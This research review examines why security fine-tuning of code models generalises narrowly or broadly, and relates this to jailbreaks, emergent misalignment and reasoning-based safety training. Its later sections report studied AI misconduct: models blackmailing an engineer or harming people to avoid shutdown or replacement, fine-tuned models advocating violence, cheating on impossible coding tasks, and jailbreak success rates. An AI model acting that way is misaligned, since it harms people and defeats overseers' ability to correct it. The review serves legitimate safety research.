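Training on SafeCoder's pairs gave almost no gain on held-out weaknesses, while the gains from SecPI's reasoning traces seem to have carried over from injection flaws to memory errors. One possible explanation is that security training teaches specific fixes. A model that has seen many repaired programs learns to check an array index or call `safe_load`, but has no fix to apply to weaknesses missing from its training data. Another possible explanation is that models can already avoid many flaws but seldom check for them without a reminder. Training then only has to make checking the default, which can help with many weaknesses.

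The two training methods make both explanations plausible. SafeCoder's loss covers only the tokens that change in each repair, and those differ from one weakness to the next. SecPI's 1,327 traces come from a teacher that had to list the possible weaknesses every time. The filter's labels include 1,888 mentions of 100 weakness types, an average of about 19 per type. The listing step appears in nearly every trace, so a student should learn it better than any single fix.

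### What each explanation predicts

The table shows what each explanation predicts for cases that the training data do not cover.

| Case outside the training data | Fix explanation | Habit explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Weakness that the base model knows but ignores | no gain | clear gain |
| Weakness that the base model does not know | no gain | no gain |
| Small model | no gain | smaller gain, because the model knows less |
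| Rule specific to one repository | no gain | the model may look for a rule, but has to find it in the project |

Only the first and third rows distinguish well between the explanations. Under both explanations, if the base model does not know a weakness, someone has to supply that knowledge.

If security fine-tuning mainly teaches a model specific fixes, a small model should do about as well as a large one on the weaknesses covered in training, because it only has to memorize the repairs. SafeCoder's results are consistent with this, as its 1-billion-parameter model reached a security rate of about 90%, the same as its 7-billion-parameter models.

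In a repository, a habit of checking might lead a model to consider whether the OpenEMR page needs a permission without helping it find the permission's name. PRECEPT's lack of any gain in repositories therefore fits both explanations.

### Code that resembles the training set

Li, Rabbi and colleagues (2024), in *An Exploratory Study on Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Secure Code Generation*, tested directly whether models learn fixes. They collected 14,622 C and C++ files from 4,900 commits that repaired known vulnerabilities, and fine-tuned CodeGen2-7B and CodeLlama-7B on them. They used LoRA and IA3, two methods that freeze the original weights and train a small number of added parameters. Each model then wrote 30 programs for each of 52 scenarios covering 11 CWEs, and CodeQL checked the programs that compiled.

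To find out why some scenarios improved, researchers picked two and searched the training files for similar safe code. In one scenario, the model must write a function that returns an array element. Without a bounds check, the function can read outside the array (CWE-125). Fine-tuned CodeGen2 wrote 19 safe programs out of 30, compared with 16 for the untuned model. The search found 88 training snippets with a similar check, and one of these checks was almost identical to the one in a generated program.

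The other scenario asks for code that removes spaces from the end of a string. If the string contains only spaces, a loop without a bounds check runs past the start of the string and writes there (CWE-787). Fine-tuned CodeLlama wrote six more safe C++ programs than the untuned model. In the training data, 203 snippets had loops that test for spaces with the same library function, `isspace`.

This is weaker evidence of copying than it looks. A difference of 16 to 19 could easily be chance. Any large collection of C code would also contain many index checks, and the untuned model already wrote safe code in half of its attempts. In the string scenario, the search probably matched the wrong feature, the call to `isspace`. A careless answer would probably make that call too, and the published answer is safe because its loop stops at the start of the string. Training again without the matching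 snippets would show whether the gains depended on them.

The programs that stopped compiling are a clearer sign of narrow learning. The table shows the settings with the largest security gain in each language, both of which used LoRA.

| | Compiles | Secure share of compiling programs | Secure and compiling, out of all |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen2-7B, C | 92.3 → 91.2 | 56.0 → 62.4 | 51.7 → 56.9 |
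| CodeLlama-7B, C++ | 82.4 → 67.6 | 59.7 → 65.1 | 49.2 → 44.0 |

CodeLlama's published gain in C++ was 5.4 points, but the number of secure programs that a developer could use fell from 384 to 343 out of 780. Li and colleagues examined the failures by hand and found that the most common cause was an undeclared name. This error would be expected from a model that has picked up the style of large projects, where another file often declares the name. Li and colleagues suggest that the models learned both fixes and other patterns that "might be hard to generalize". On ordinary exercises, however, CodeLlama's score with LoRA hardly changed.

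If training mainly teaches fixes, training on more fixes for a weakness should bring larger gains on it. Li and colleagues trained models on 100 to 507 commits that repaired buffer errors (CWE-119), then tested them on three scenarios for that weakness in both C and C++. With LoRA, the share of CodeGen2's compiling programs that were secure rose from 62.5% to 79.2% in C but fell from 81.2% to 62.5% in C++. CodeLlama showed no steady trend. With only 90 programs per setting, the experiment is too small to show whether more fixes help.

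### Fine-tuning can hide what a model already knows

Fine-tuning can stop a model from using what it knows, so a narrow gain does not prove that the model lacks knowledge. In *SimSCOOD*, Hajipour, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested this on ordinary coding tasks. They removed about 3% of the fine-tuning data, such as all programs that contain the keyword `else`, and tested the models on programs of that kind. They compared each score with that of the same model fine-tuned on all the data.

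Hajipour and colleagues removed programs that shared a language element from the fine-tuning data, then tested the models on writing code from a description. CodeT5, with 220 million parameters, kept only 16% of the score it reached with the full data, or 35% when fine-tuned with LoRA. Code Llama, with 13 billion parameters, kept 65%. All of these models had seen the missing elements in pre-training. Restoring half of the removed data, about 1.5% of the whole set, raised the three figures to 94%, 100% and 86%.

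The score counts only programs identical to the reference, so a correct program written another way is marked wrong. Even so, the pattern may explain why StarCoder-1B did slightly worse on held-out weaknesses after SafeCoder's training, if that drop was not just noise. The quick recovery also suggests that a few examples of each weakness may be enough if the model has already learned the safe version.

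Freezing the original weights seems to preserve the model's existing abilities, but security gains can transfer without it. SecPI updates all the weights, and its gains still extended to new languages and probably to new weakness types.

### What SecPI's models learned from

SecPI's ablations test the habit explanation more directly. Wang and colleagues trained QwQ 32B on three equally large problem sets. The first was the usual security-relevant set. The second came from the same collection, KodCode, but contained only problems that a language model had judged irrelevant to security. The third consisted of competition puzzles. For all three, the teacher was instructed to list and rule out CWEs in its traces. A separate experiment kept the security-relevant problems and changed the teacher.

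| QwQ 32B on CWEval | Secure share of working code | Secure-and-working rate | Implied working rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 57.5 | 48.2 | 83.8 |
| Untrained, with the security instruction in the prompt | 77.6 | 60.7 | 78.2 |
| Competition puzzles, traces by DeepSeek R1 | 65.0 | 45.9 | 70.6 |
| KodCode problems irrelevant to security, traces by R1 | 83.4 | 55.8 | 66.9 |
| Security-relevant problems, traces by R1 | 87.5 | 62.2 | 71.1 |
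| Security-relevant problems, traces by QwQ itself | 74.9 | 56.8 | 75.8 |
| Security-relevant problems, traces by Qwen 32B | 75.3 | 48.2 | 64.0 |

Training on problems irrelevant to security raised the share of secure code by 25.9 points, compared with 30.0 for security-relevant problems. The fix explanation does not predict such a large gain from the irrelevant problems, because they offer few flaws to repair. But their traces were still full of security analysis because the teacher was told to provide it, and some of that analysis may have described real fixes. The choice of problems mattered more when the code also had to work. The share of code that was both secure and working rose by 7.6 points with the irrelevant problems and 14.0 with the relevant ones.

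Training on competition puzzles raised the share of secure code by only 7.5 percentage points and lowered the share that was both secure and working. Wang and colleagues think the teacher model mostly invented security concerns for these puzzles, which stand alone and use no outside libraries. So the student model apparently has to practise listing weaknesses on realistic code, where a file name or a library call gives it something to reason about.

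The most direct evidence for the habit explanation is the row in which QwQ was trained on its own traces. Those traces could not contain any knowledge that QwQ lacked, yet the secure share rose by 17.4 points, more than half of the gain from R1's traces. It reached 74.9%, close to the 77.6% that the untrained model reached with the instruction in its prompt. Training made QwQ do by default what it could already do when asked. The gain from R1's traces was 12.6 points larger, either because they contain more security knowledge or because their analysis is more thorough.

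Another experiment, which changed the teacher's prompt, suggests that the student needs to learn how to search for weaknesses as well as how to fix them. Naming the correct CWE in the prompt helped the untrained QwQ more than any other prompt. But the traces that a teacher wrote with this hint trained a much less secure student than those written with the general instruction. If the training mainly passed on fixes, the hinted traces should have worked best, because the hint lets the teacher go straight to the correct defence. Wang and colleagues found that the hint led the teacher to treat the CWE as a given requirement and skip the search for it. The student's prompt contains no such hint, so the student has to do a search that its training traces left out.

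The effect of the amount of data also fits the habit explanation, though less clearly. Training on the first 437 problems, a third of the set, raised the secure share by more than 20 points and the secure-and-working rate by almost 10, and the other 890 problems added the rest of the gains. The five most common weaknesses make up 41% of the labels, so each of the other types appears only about four times in a third of the data. That seems too few for the model to learn each fix separately, but the five common types may make up much of the test.

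Nearly all of QwQ's decline on LiveCodeBench came with the same 437 problems as the early gain. This may be an example of a habit spreading to places where it does not help.

### Naming the weakness is often enough

If models know the fixes, telling them which flaw to avoid should work almost as well as explaining how to avoid it. *Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation* describes a test of this on six open and six commercial models. One language model reads the task and predicts which CWEs could arise. The code model, which has no extra training, then receives these CWEs in its prompt with MITRE's descriptions and advice.

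| CyberNative benchmark | Share of safe code |
|---|---|
| General instruction to write secure code | 33.9 |
| Randomly chosen CWEs | 44.2 |
| Model reviews and repairs its own draft | 54.9 |
| Number and name of the relevant CWEs only | 88.0 |
| Relevant CWEs with descriptions and advice | 91.2 |

A CWE's number and name contain no fix, so the code models must have supplied the fixes themselves. The low score for self-review suggests that their difficulty is finding the relevant weakness. This benchmark measures only safety, but the gain also held on CWEval, where the average share of code that was both secure and working rose from 49.7% to 69.6%. Some of the gain comes from the model that chose the CWEs, which may know more about security than the model that wrote the code.

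*Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026) reports similar evidence. Models could identify vulnerabilities in programs they had written, and one delivered insecure code with a comment that it was highly insecure for a real application.

### What the models represent internally

Researchers can also look for security knowledge inside a model. They usually use a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns to predict a label from the numbers the model computes as it reads a program. If the probe succeeds, the model contains the information but may not use it.

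Yu, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Mixture of Linear Corrections Generates Secure Code*, trained one probe for each of the nine CWEs in SVEN's data, using Qwen2.5-Coder models of three sizes. They also prompted the models with a description of the weakness and four examples, and asked whether a new program was vulnerable.

| Accuracy in telling vulnerable code from secure code | 3B | 7B | 14B |
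|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model | 51 | 49 | 40 |
| Linear probe | 69 | 79 | 82 |

The models' answers were no better than guessing, while the probes were right much more often, especially in larger models. This fits the habit explanation, which predicts that a small model has less knowledge to draw on. The probes' accuracies may be somewhat high, though, because the training and test programs came from a random split. The split can put one half of a pair in each set, and the similarity between the halves can then help the probe.

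Melo, Catarino and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Know but Can't Linearly Say*, kept the vulnerable and repaired versions of each program together. They studied eight models with 6.7 to 15 billion parameters on C programs. A probe judging single programs reached an AUROC of only about 0.65, meaning it ranked a random vulnerable program above a random secure one about 65% of the time. Comparing two versions of the same program was much easier. For each model, they averaged the difference in activations between vulnerable and repaired versions to get a direction in activation space. In 87% to 88% of new pairs, the vulnerable version lay further along this direction.

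The direction also carried over between weaknesses. When Melo and colleagues computed it from one family of flaws and tested it on the others, it ordered 83.9% of the pairs correctly on average, and 70% to 75% where injection flaws were involved. The habit explanation depends on a general sense of which code is riskier, and this result is close to that. But a direction learned from repairs may partly reflect what any edit to a program looks like. Melo and colleagues could not rule this out because hardly any comparable pairs of C programs from ordinary refactoring exist.

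A general direction does not mean that one change can make all code safer. Yan and Yao (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation*, studied five CWEs in Llama-3.1-8B. For each CWE, they ranked the model's attention heads, which move information between tokens, by how well a probe could read security from them. They then switched off the top 256 heads one at a time and measured how much the model's preference for safe code changed. A head's rank had almost no correlation with the size of this change, so the heads where security was easiest to read were not generally the ones that most affected what the model wrote.

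Yan and Yao also fine-tuned the whole model on 5,000 safe and correct programs it had written, 1,000 for each CWE. They compared this with steering, which leaves the weights unchanged and adds fixed vectors to selected attention heads as the model generates code.

| Llama-3.1-8B | Vulnerable programs, untuned → fine-tuned | Correct programs, untuned → fine-tuned | Vulnerable programs with steering |
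|---|---|---|---|
| Path traversal | 32.9 → 25.7 | 72.9 → 52.9 | 30.0 |
| Cross-site scripting | 54.9 → 70.6 | 90.2 → 72.5 | 3.9 |
| Code injection | 51.0 → 47.1 | 25.5 → 2.0 | 37.2 |
| Faulty certificate checks | 5.9 → 19.6 | 41.2 → 51.0 | 7.8 |
| Unsafe deserialization | 64.7 → 23.5 | 58.8 → 45.1 | 0.0 |

Like QwQ, this model trained only on its own output, but that output was finished code without reasoning traces. The model did worse on two of the five weaknesses, even though all five were in the training data. Each row covers only 51 to 70 tasks, so the certificate result amounts to about seven more vulnerable programs.

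Steering worked best where the repairs resemble each other. Fixing unsafe deserialization usually means replacing one kind of loading function, while more than half of the path traversal pairs had no single identifiable kind of fix. The steering figures are optimistic because Yan and Yao chose the settings on the test tasks, but the pattern suggests that in models of this size, much of what separates safe from unsafe code is specific to each weakness. A written trace may overcome this limit because the model can work out the relevant flaw in words before it writes any code.

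### Larger models, newer models and different training

Wang and colleagues write that no earlier post-training method had shown strong transfer across categories of weakness. But SecPI differs from the earlier work in more than its training method. The held-out tests of SVEN and SafeCoder, and the study by Li and colleagues, used models with at most 7 billion parameters. SecPI's models have 14 to 70 billion, are newer, and had already learned to reason before the security training. The tests also changed from static analysis to running the code.

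The published results only partly separate these factors. Size alone does not predict the gain among SecPI's four models. Llama 70B, the largest model, had the smallest rise in the secure share on CWEval, and QwQ 32B had the largest rise. Nobody has published SecPI results for a model of SafeCoder's size, where transfer should be weakest if the habit explanation is right.

Using a newer model is not enough either, since SVEN had almost no net benefit on the recent open models that Huang and colleagues tested. Their test did not measure held-out weaknesses separately, but the result makes it less likely that SVEN's limits came only from the age of its models.

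SafeCoder's flat held-out results also understate what small models have learned. Ordinary instruction tuning improved StarCoder-1B on YAML loading and password hashing, so the model must have learned the safe versions in pre-training. The gain in password hashing disappeared when SafeCoder's security examples were added, so the training on fixes seems to have displaced knowledge the model would otherwise have used.

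The missing comparison of reasoning traces with finished code would be most useful if it covered models from about 1 to 32 billion parameters. Before training, researchers could quiz each model on every weakness, as Patir and colleagues did with secure coding rules, and then compare its gains on the weaknesses it knew with its gains on the others. If, among weaknesses left out of the training examples, models improved only on those they already knew, that would be strong evidence for the habit explanation.

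## What does this suggest about other targeted safety training?

Secure coding is one case of a common problem in AI safety. Developers train a model with examples that cover a small part of what it can do, then rely on the trained behaviour in situations the examples left out. They do the same when they teach models to refuse harmful requests or be honest with users. With code, training on finished fixes helped mostly on tasks similar to the examples, while training on security reasoning seems to have generalized further. Other kinds of safety training may or may not follow this pattern.

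### Safety training that covers less than the model can do

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) studied why safety-trained models still answer disguised harmful requests, and proposed two causes. The first is competing objectives, where a prompt makes following instructions conflict with staying safe. The second is mismatched generalization. Pre-training uses far more text, and more varied text, than safety training does, so a model gains abilities that no safety example covers. For instance, it may be able to follow instructions in an unusual format even though every example of a refusal was in ordinary prose. The model can then follow a harmful request in that format because its safety training doesn't make it refuse.

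Attacks based on these two ideas succeeded on more than 96% of the harmful prompts that Wei and colleagues tried on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, leading models of early 2023. They expect the mismatch to widen in larger models unless safety training grows with the models' abilities. They recommend "safety-capability parity", meaning that safety mechanisms should be as sophisticated as the model they protect.

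Code models show a similar mismatch. They can write working programs far beyond the range of SafeCoder's training pairs, but fine-tuning on those pairs usually leaves their code about as insecure as before on weaknesses the pairs don't cover.

Security fine-tuning differs from refusal training in some ways, though. Refusals look much the same on any subject, so a model that fails to refuse is already able to and has only failed to recognize that it should. Secure code needs a different defence for each weakness, and sometimes depends on information the model can't have in advance, such as the name of a permission in OpenEMR. The users also differ, since the attackers that Wei and colleagues describe look for gaps on purpose, while a developer who asks for a search box runs into one by accident.

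A closer match is a failure in Anthropic's Claude 4 models. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Teaching Claude Why*. In fictional scenarios where a model working as an agent could, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, Claude 4 sometimes did so. They concluded that the main cause was a gap in the safety training, rather than some part of the training that encouraged this behavior. Nearly all the safety training was chat without tools, which had been enough while people mostly used the models for chat. Outside that setting, the model fell back on what it had learned in pre-training. When they added descriptions of tools to the same chat exercises, misconduct fell faster during training, even though the model had no use for the tools.

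The step from short functions to coding agents is similar. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) argues that current alignment training assumes a model will keep behaving well when developers equip it with tools and other software, and that researchers have neglected this assumption.

Safe behaviour may also be especially hard to transfer. In *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) trained agents to copy either a safe teacher or one that ignored safety, using a simple control problem, a simulated drone and a Llama 3.2 model that handles customer records. The two teachers were about equally easy to copy on the training tasks, but the safe one was considerably harder to copy on new tasks.

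Their explanation uses the Lipschitz constant. If f gives the right behaviour for each task, the constant is the upper limit, over all pairs of different tasks a and b, of

‖f(a) − f(b)‖ / ‖a − b‖

When this constant is high, a small change in the task can require a large change in behaviour, which makes f hard to learn from a limited set of tasks. For a simple class of control problems, Slutzky and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, adding a safety requirement can make the constant arbitrarily larger.

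Secure code seems to have this property. A program that greets a user in a terminal is nearly the same as one that greets the user on a web page if safety is ignored, but the safe versions differ because only the web page needs its text escaped. The proof does not cover language models, so the customer-records experiment is the only evidence for them.

### Insecure code and general misbehaviour

The effects of training can also spread much further than intended. In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that after they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with vulnerable code, the model gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts that it suggested violence as a way to make quick cash and advocated eradicating humans. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

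Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, repeated the experiment at OpenAI with controls. GPT-4o wrote both secure and insecure answers to the same coding requests. The researchers then built similar datasets for eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, with 6,000 questions each and three kinds of answer: correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong. They asked each fine-tuned model 44 open-ended questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and counted an answer as misaligned only if it showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts.

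Training on any of the sets of wrong answers made the model misaligned, while training on correct answers never did. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice listed robbing a bank first. Insecure code had a weaker effect than bad advice, probably in part because the model trained on it often replied with code, which the grader didn't count as misaligned.

Later work supports the role of the controls. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open-weight models on 13 harmful datasets. For 12 of the datasets, they trained controls on the same prompts with good answers, and the controls' misalignment stayed near zero. They excluded test questions on the subject each model was trained on, such as malware requests for models trained on insecure code. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) likewise reports that the effects of misaligned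 fine-tuning spread in every model and subject tested, while aligned fine-tuning rarely produced misaligned answers.

Researchers still disagree about why the effects of such narrow training spread. One account is that the model learns to imitate many kinds of character in pre-training, and harmful examples strengthen a malicious one. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues looked for this character with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal activity into separate features. Of 2.1 million features, one they call a "toxic persona" controlled misalignment most strongly. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models behave better. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) adds that such a persona direction can be extracted from a model before any harmful fine-tuning.

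Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute this account. They used the original model's internal activity to measure how far each of 822 test prompts lay from the training data, then scored how malicious the fine-tuned model's answers were. Answers tended to be less malicious the farther the prompt was from the training data, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. They report the best-fitting layer of each model, which makes the correlation look stronger, but the pattern held across many layers. Models that were told to act evil showed no such consistent pattern, as one would expect if the fine-tuned models had not adopted a general evil character. Rewriting the same content in a different format, such as turning advice into code, also reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average.

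Both accounts may be partly right, since harmful training could strengthen an existing character that appears mainly on prompts near the training data. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) also found that misalignment spreads unevenly and that a model's activity before fine-tuning partly predicts how it spreads.

The effect is also fragile. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues removed it with about 200 harmless examples. But *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a similarly quick recovery was largely due to the lengths of the training responses. Once this was corrected for, models repeatedly became misaligned and recovered. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), half of each training set was ordinary chat, and only one of six models trained on harmful advice became clearly misaligned (18%).

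### Why harm can spread where skill does not

Fine-tuning on insecure code can thus change how a model talks about money and power, while fine-tuning on secure code may not even help with a different weakness. These results are compatible because emergent misalignment is a change in general disposition, and secure coding depends more on applying knowledge to a particular case. A model needs no new knowledge to suggest robbing a bank, only a greater tendency to suggest it. By contrast, a model that writes safe SQL still has to notice that an XPath query carries the same risk and know how to pass a value into it safely.

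The starting points differ too. An ordinary assistant almost never recommends a bank robbery, so even a modest rate of malicious answers is a striking change. The controls trained on correct answers can't be used to tell whether good training spreads, because a model that already behaves well on these questions has little room to improve.

SVEN's insecure prefix, which was trained to make a model write insecure code, helps to separate whether training is helpful or harmful from what it teaches. Its effect on held-out weaknesses was only a fifth to two fifths as large as on trained ones, so the skill of writing insecure code generalized poorly. This comparison is rough because SVEN's model was a small code completer, with no assistant character that training could corrupt.

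Good dispositions also seem to generalize. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) replaced 5% of an OpenAI model's reinforcement learning data with health conversations and rewarded traits such as honesty and caution. The other 95% was the same as for a comparison model. The model trained on health scored higher on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health, by 11.3 points on average. On a test of whether models cheat when given impossible coding tasks, its score rose from 0.136 to 0.400.

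A version trained on conversations from twelve domains improved on 44 of 53 independent tests, by 9.1 points on average. On new conversations similar to its training data, it gained 20.1 points. Dividing the first gain by the second gives a transfer fraction of about 0.45, compared with 0.06 for SafeCoder, although the tests are too different for a close comparison. When Jagadeesh and colleagues kept the conversations but rewarded ordinary helpfulness instead, they found no significant gain on ten representative tests. So the transfer came from the reward rather than the conversation topics.

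Part of the improvement comes from refusing more often. Refusals rose from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment tests and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday chat. But when neither model refused, the trained one still scored higher on 19 of 20 tests.

In the same study, Jagadeesh and colleagues fine-tuned two models to give bad medical advice and measured how far the models' scores fell. Both harm and good conduct spread in this experiment.

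| Average fall in score (scale 0 to 1) | Two health tests | Three tests outside health |
|---|---|---|
| Model before reinforcement learning | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| Model trained on beneficial traits | 0.26 | 0.10 |

In the first model, the harm outside health was as large as the harm within it. The model trained on beneficial traits still learned to give worse medical advice, but most of the harm was limited to health. Because the comparison model had no reinforcement learning, some of this protection may come from reinforcement learning in general.

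This distinction fits the evidence on code. A habit of checking for weaknesses is a disposition, and it helps wherever the model already knows the defence. This may be why SecPI's gains spread further than SafeCoder's. Distance from the training data still matters for both. SVEN's clearest held-out gains were on tasks close to its training data, just as malicious answers were strongest on prompts close to the harmful examples.

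### Training models to reason over written rules

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a well-known attempt to make good behaviour generalize through reasoning, which the company used to train its o-series models. Developers start with a model trained to be helpful but without any safety data. They put the relevant safety rules in its prompt, have it reason about a request and answer it, and then delete the rules from the prompt before training on the result. This teaches the model to recall the rules and apply them when they aren't in the prompt. Finally, during reinforcement learning, a second model that can see the rules scores the answers.

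SecPI works in much the same way, except that OpenAI's prompts contain the rules, while SecPI's rely on what the teacher model has already learned.

OpenAI reports that the method generalized strongly to safety situations outside the training data, but its announcement gives no figures for this. It does give an example relevant to mismatched generalization, in which a user writes a forbidden request in a simple cipher and o1 decodes it in its reasoning, checks the policy and refuses. The published results can't show how much of the improvement came from the method, because they compare o1 with GPT-4o and other companies' models, which differ from o1 in much more than safety training.

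Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, tested the approach on open models. They trained six smaller student models, of up to 14 billion parameters, on traces from seven reasoning models. The students picked up the style of reasoning but still gave some unsafe answers. For many of the prompts where a student failed, more than half of eight new attempts were safe. The student's internal activity on unsafe answers was also closer to that of the model before training, which suggests that training had not removed the old behaviour.

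Pathmanathan and Huang therefore generated eight answers and picked the one whose internal activity was furthest from the original model's. This reduced the attack success rate by 28% to 35% across three sets of attacks, but it also somewhat reduced general ability. Their finding matches Anthropic's explanation of the blackmail failures, in which the model also fell back on earlier habits. Training on the traces reduced general ability too. Qwen 14B lost about half of its score on general tests when it learned from a teacher with 1.5 billion parameters, while SecPI's models lost much less on LiveCodeBench.

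Two further studies support training on reasoning. *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines* (2025) argues that reasoning makes a model use safety knowledge it already has, whereas plain refusal training encourages it to match patterns. This resembles the habit explanation for code. *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) reports fewer serious violations of principles that were absent from training, including in new domains, although the model receives the new principles in its prompt.

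### Examples of good conduct or reasons for it

Research on secure code lacks a comparison between training a model on the right action and training it on the reasons for that action. Two studies from May 2026 come closer to making one. Kutasov and colleagues fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on invented scenarios much like their tests, which tempt a model to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

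| Training data | Size in tokens | Misconduct in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| The model declines the temptation | about 30 million | 15% |
| The model declines and reasons about its values | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more data | about 85 million | about 1% |
| The model advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

The examples in the second row all show the right action in situations similar to the tests, and they barely helped. Adding the reasons for the action helped far more. These reasons were explained in the visible answer, since all of this training had extended thinking turned off. The advice data used a twenty-eighth as many tokens as the largest set and worked as well, although the model itself never faces temptation in it.

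Some of the gain may come from better answers in general. As the last step in making the advice data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written constitution, and without that step misconduct rose to 19%. Anthropic also tested its own models with its own scenarios, so other developers may see different results.

Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios like the blackmail test, and it almost never blackmailed anyone in that test. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which never trained on such scenarios. SafeCoder's gains were also mostly limited to the weaknesses in its training data.

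In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained a model on reasons and examples separately. They first used synthetic documents that discuss a written specification of the model's values, then single chat exchanges that show good conduct. In the test, the model acts as a company's email agent, finds out that it may be replaced, and can do harm to prevent that.

| Rate of harmful action | Before | Examples with reasoning traces | Documents, then examples |
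|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |

The middle column imitates only the supervised stage of deliberative alignment, so it probably understates how well the full method works. With up to 80,000 examples, Qwen3-32B also caught up without the documents.

A small experiment in the same study shows how the reasons a model is taught for a behavior might affect how that behavior generalizes. Li, Wichers and colleagues trained two copies of a Llama model on identical statements of preference about cheese. They had first trained one copy on documents that explain these preferences by a concern for affordable goods, and the other on documents that explain them by a liking for American things. The first copy then preferred cheaper options in art and transport, and the second took more pro-American positions in politics.

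SafeCoder's RSA pair leaves the same ambiguity, because a model that prefers 2048 to 1024 may only have learned to prefer larger numbers.

Detailed rules can also help. Li, Wichers and colleagues added either explanations or many specific rules to a set of five rules, and both versions reduced harmful actions. Qwen2.5-32B twisted its rules to justify harm in 20% of cases with the original five, 12% with the longer list and 2% with the explanations.

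### Is secure coding a good model of safety training?

Secure coding is a good test case mainly because researchers can run the program and see whether an attack on it works. Studies of emergent misalignment instead depend on language models as judges. When Li, Dai and colleagues scored 200 answers by hand, the correlation with their judge was about 0.6, and Domingues and colleagues cite evidence that measured rates change substantially with a different judge or threshold. Functional tests also show whether a model has become safe by doing less, which OpenAI could detect only by counting refusals separately. The CWE catalogue gives researchers a ready-made list of categories to leave out of training, though the categories overlap.

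For both code and blackmail, training on examples close to the test mostly improved results on similar examples, and models fell back on earlier behavior when the setting changed. Training on reasons appears to carry over better in both fields, although for code nobody has isolated the reasons as the cause.

However, the most serious failures in other areas don't come from a lack of knowledge. In the blackmail scenarios, the model knows what blackmail is and has a goal that blackmail would serve. A code model gains nothing by forgetting to escape a name, so we can learn little from secure coding about what a model does when safety conflicts with its goal. Running a program also doesn't reveal whether the model is being deceptive, or whether it would write the same code if nobody were testing it. The evidence on code also comes mostly from open models with at most 70 billion parameters, while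 OpenAI and Anthropic ran their experiments on their own models, which are probably much larger.

Results from secure coding should therefore predict fairly well how other safety training will generalize when safe behaviour depends on the details of each case, as when a medical assistant has to know which drugs interact, or an agent has to follow one company's rules on customer data. They are a poor guide to whether a model will lie or resist shutdown, which depends more on its dispositions. To connect the two, researchers could train a model on security reasoning alone and then run the kind of tests outside coding that Jagadeesh and colleagues used after training on health alone.
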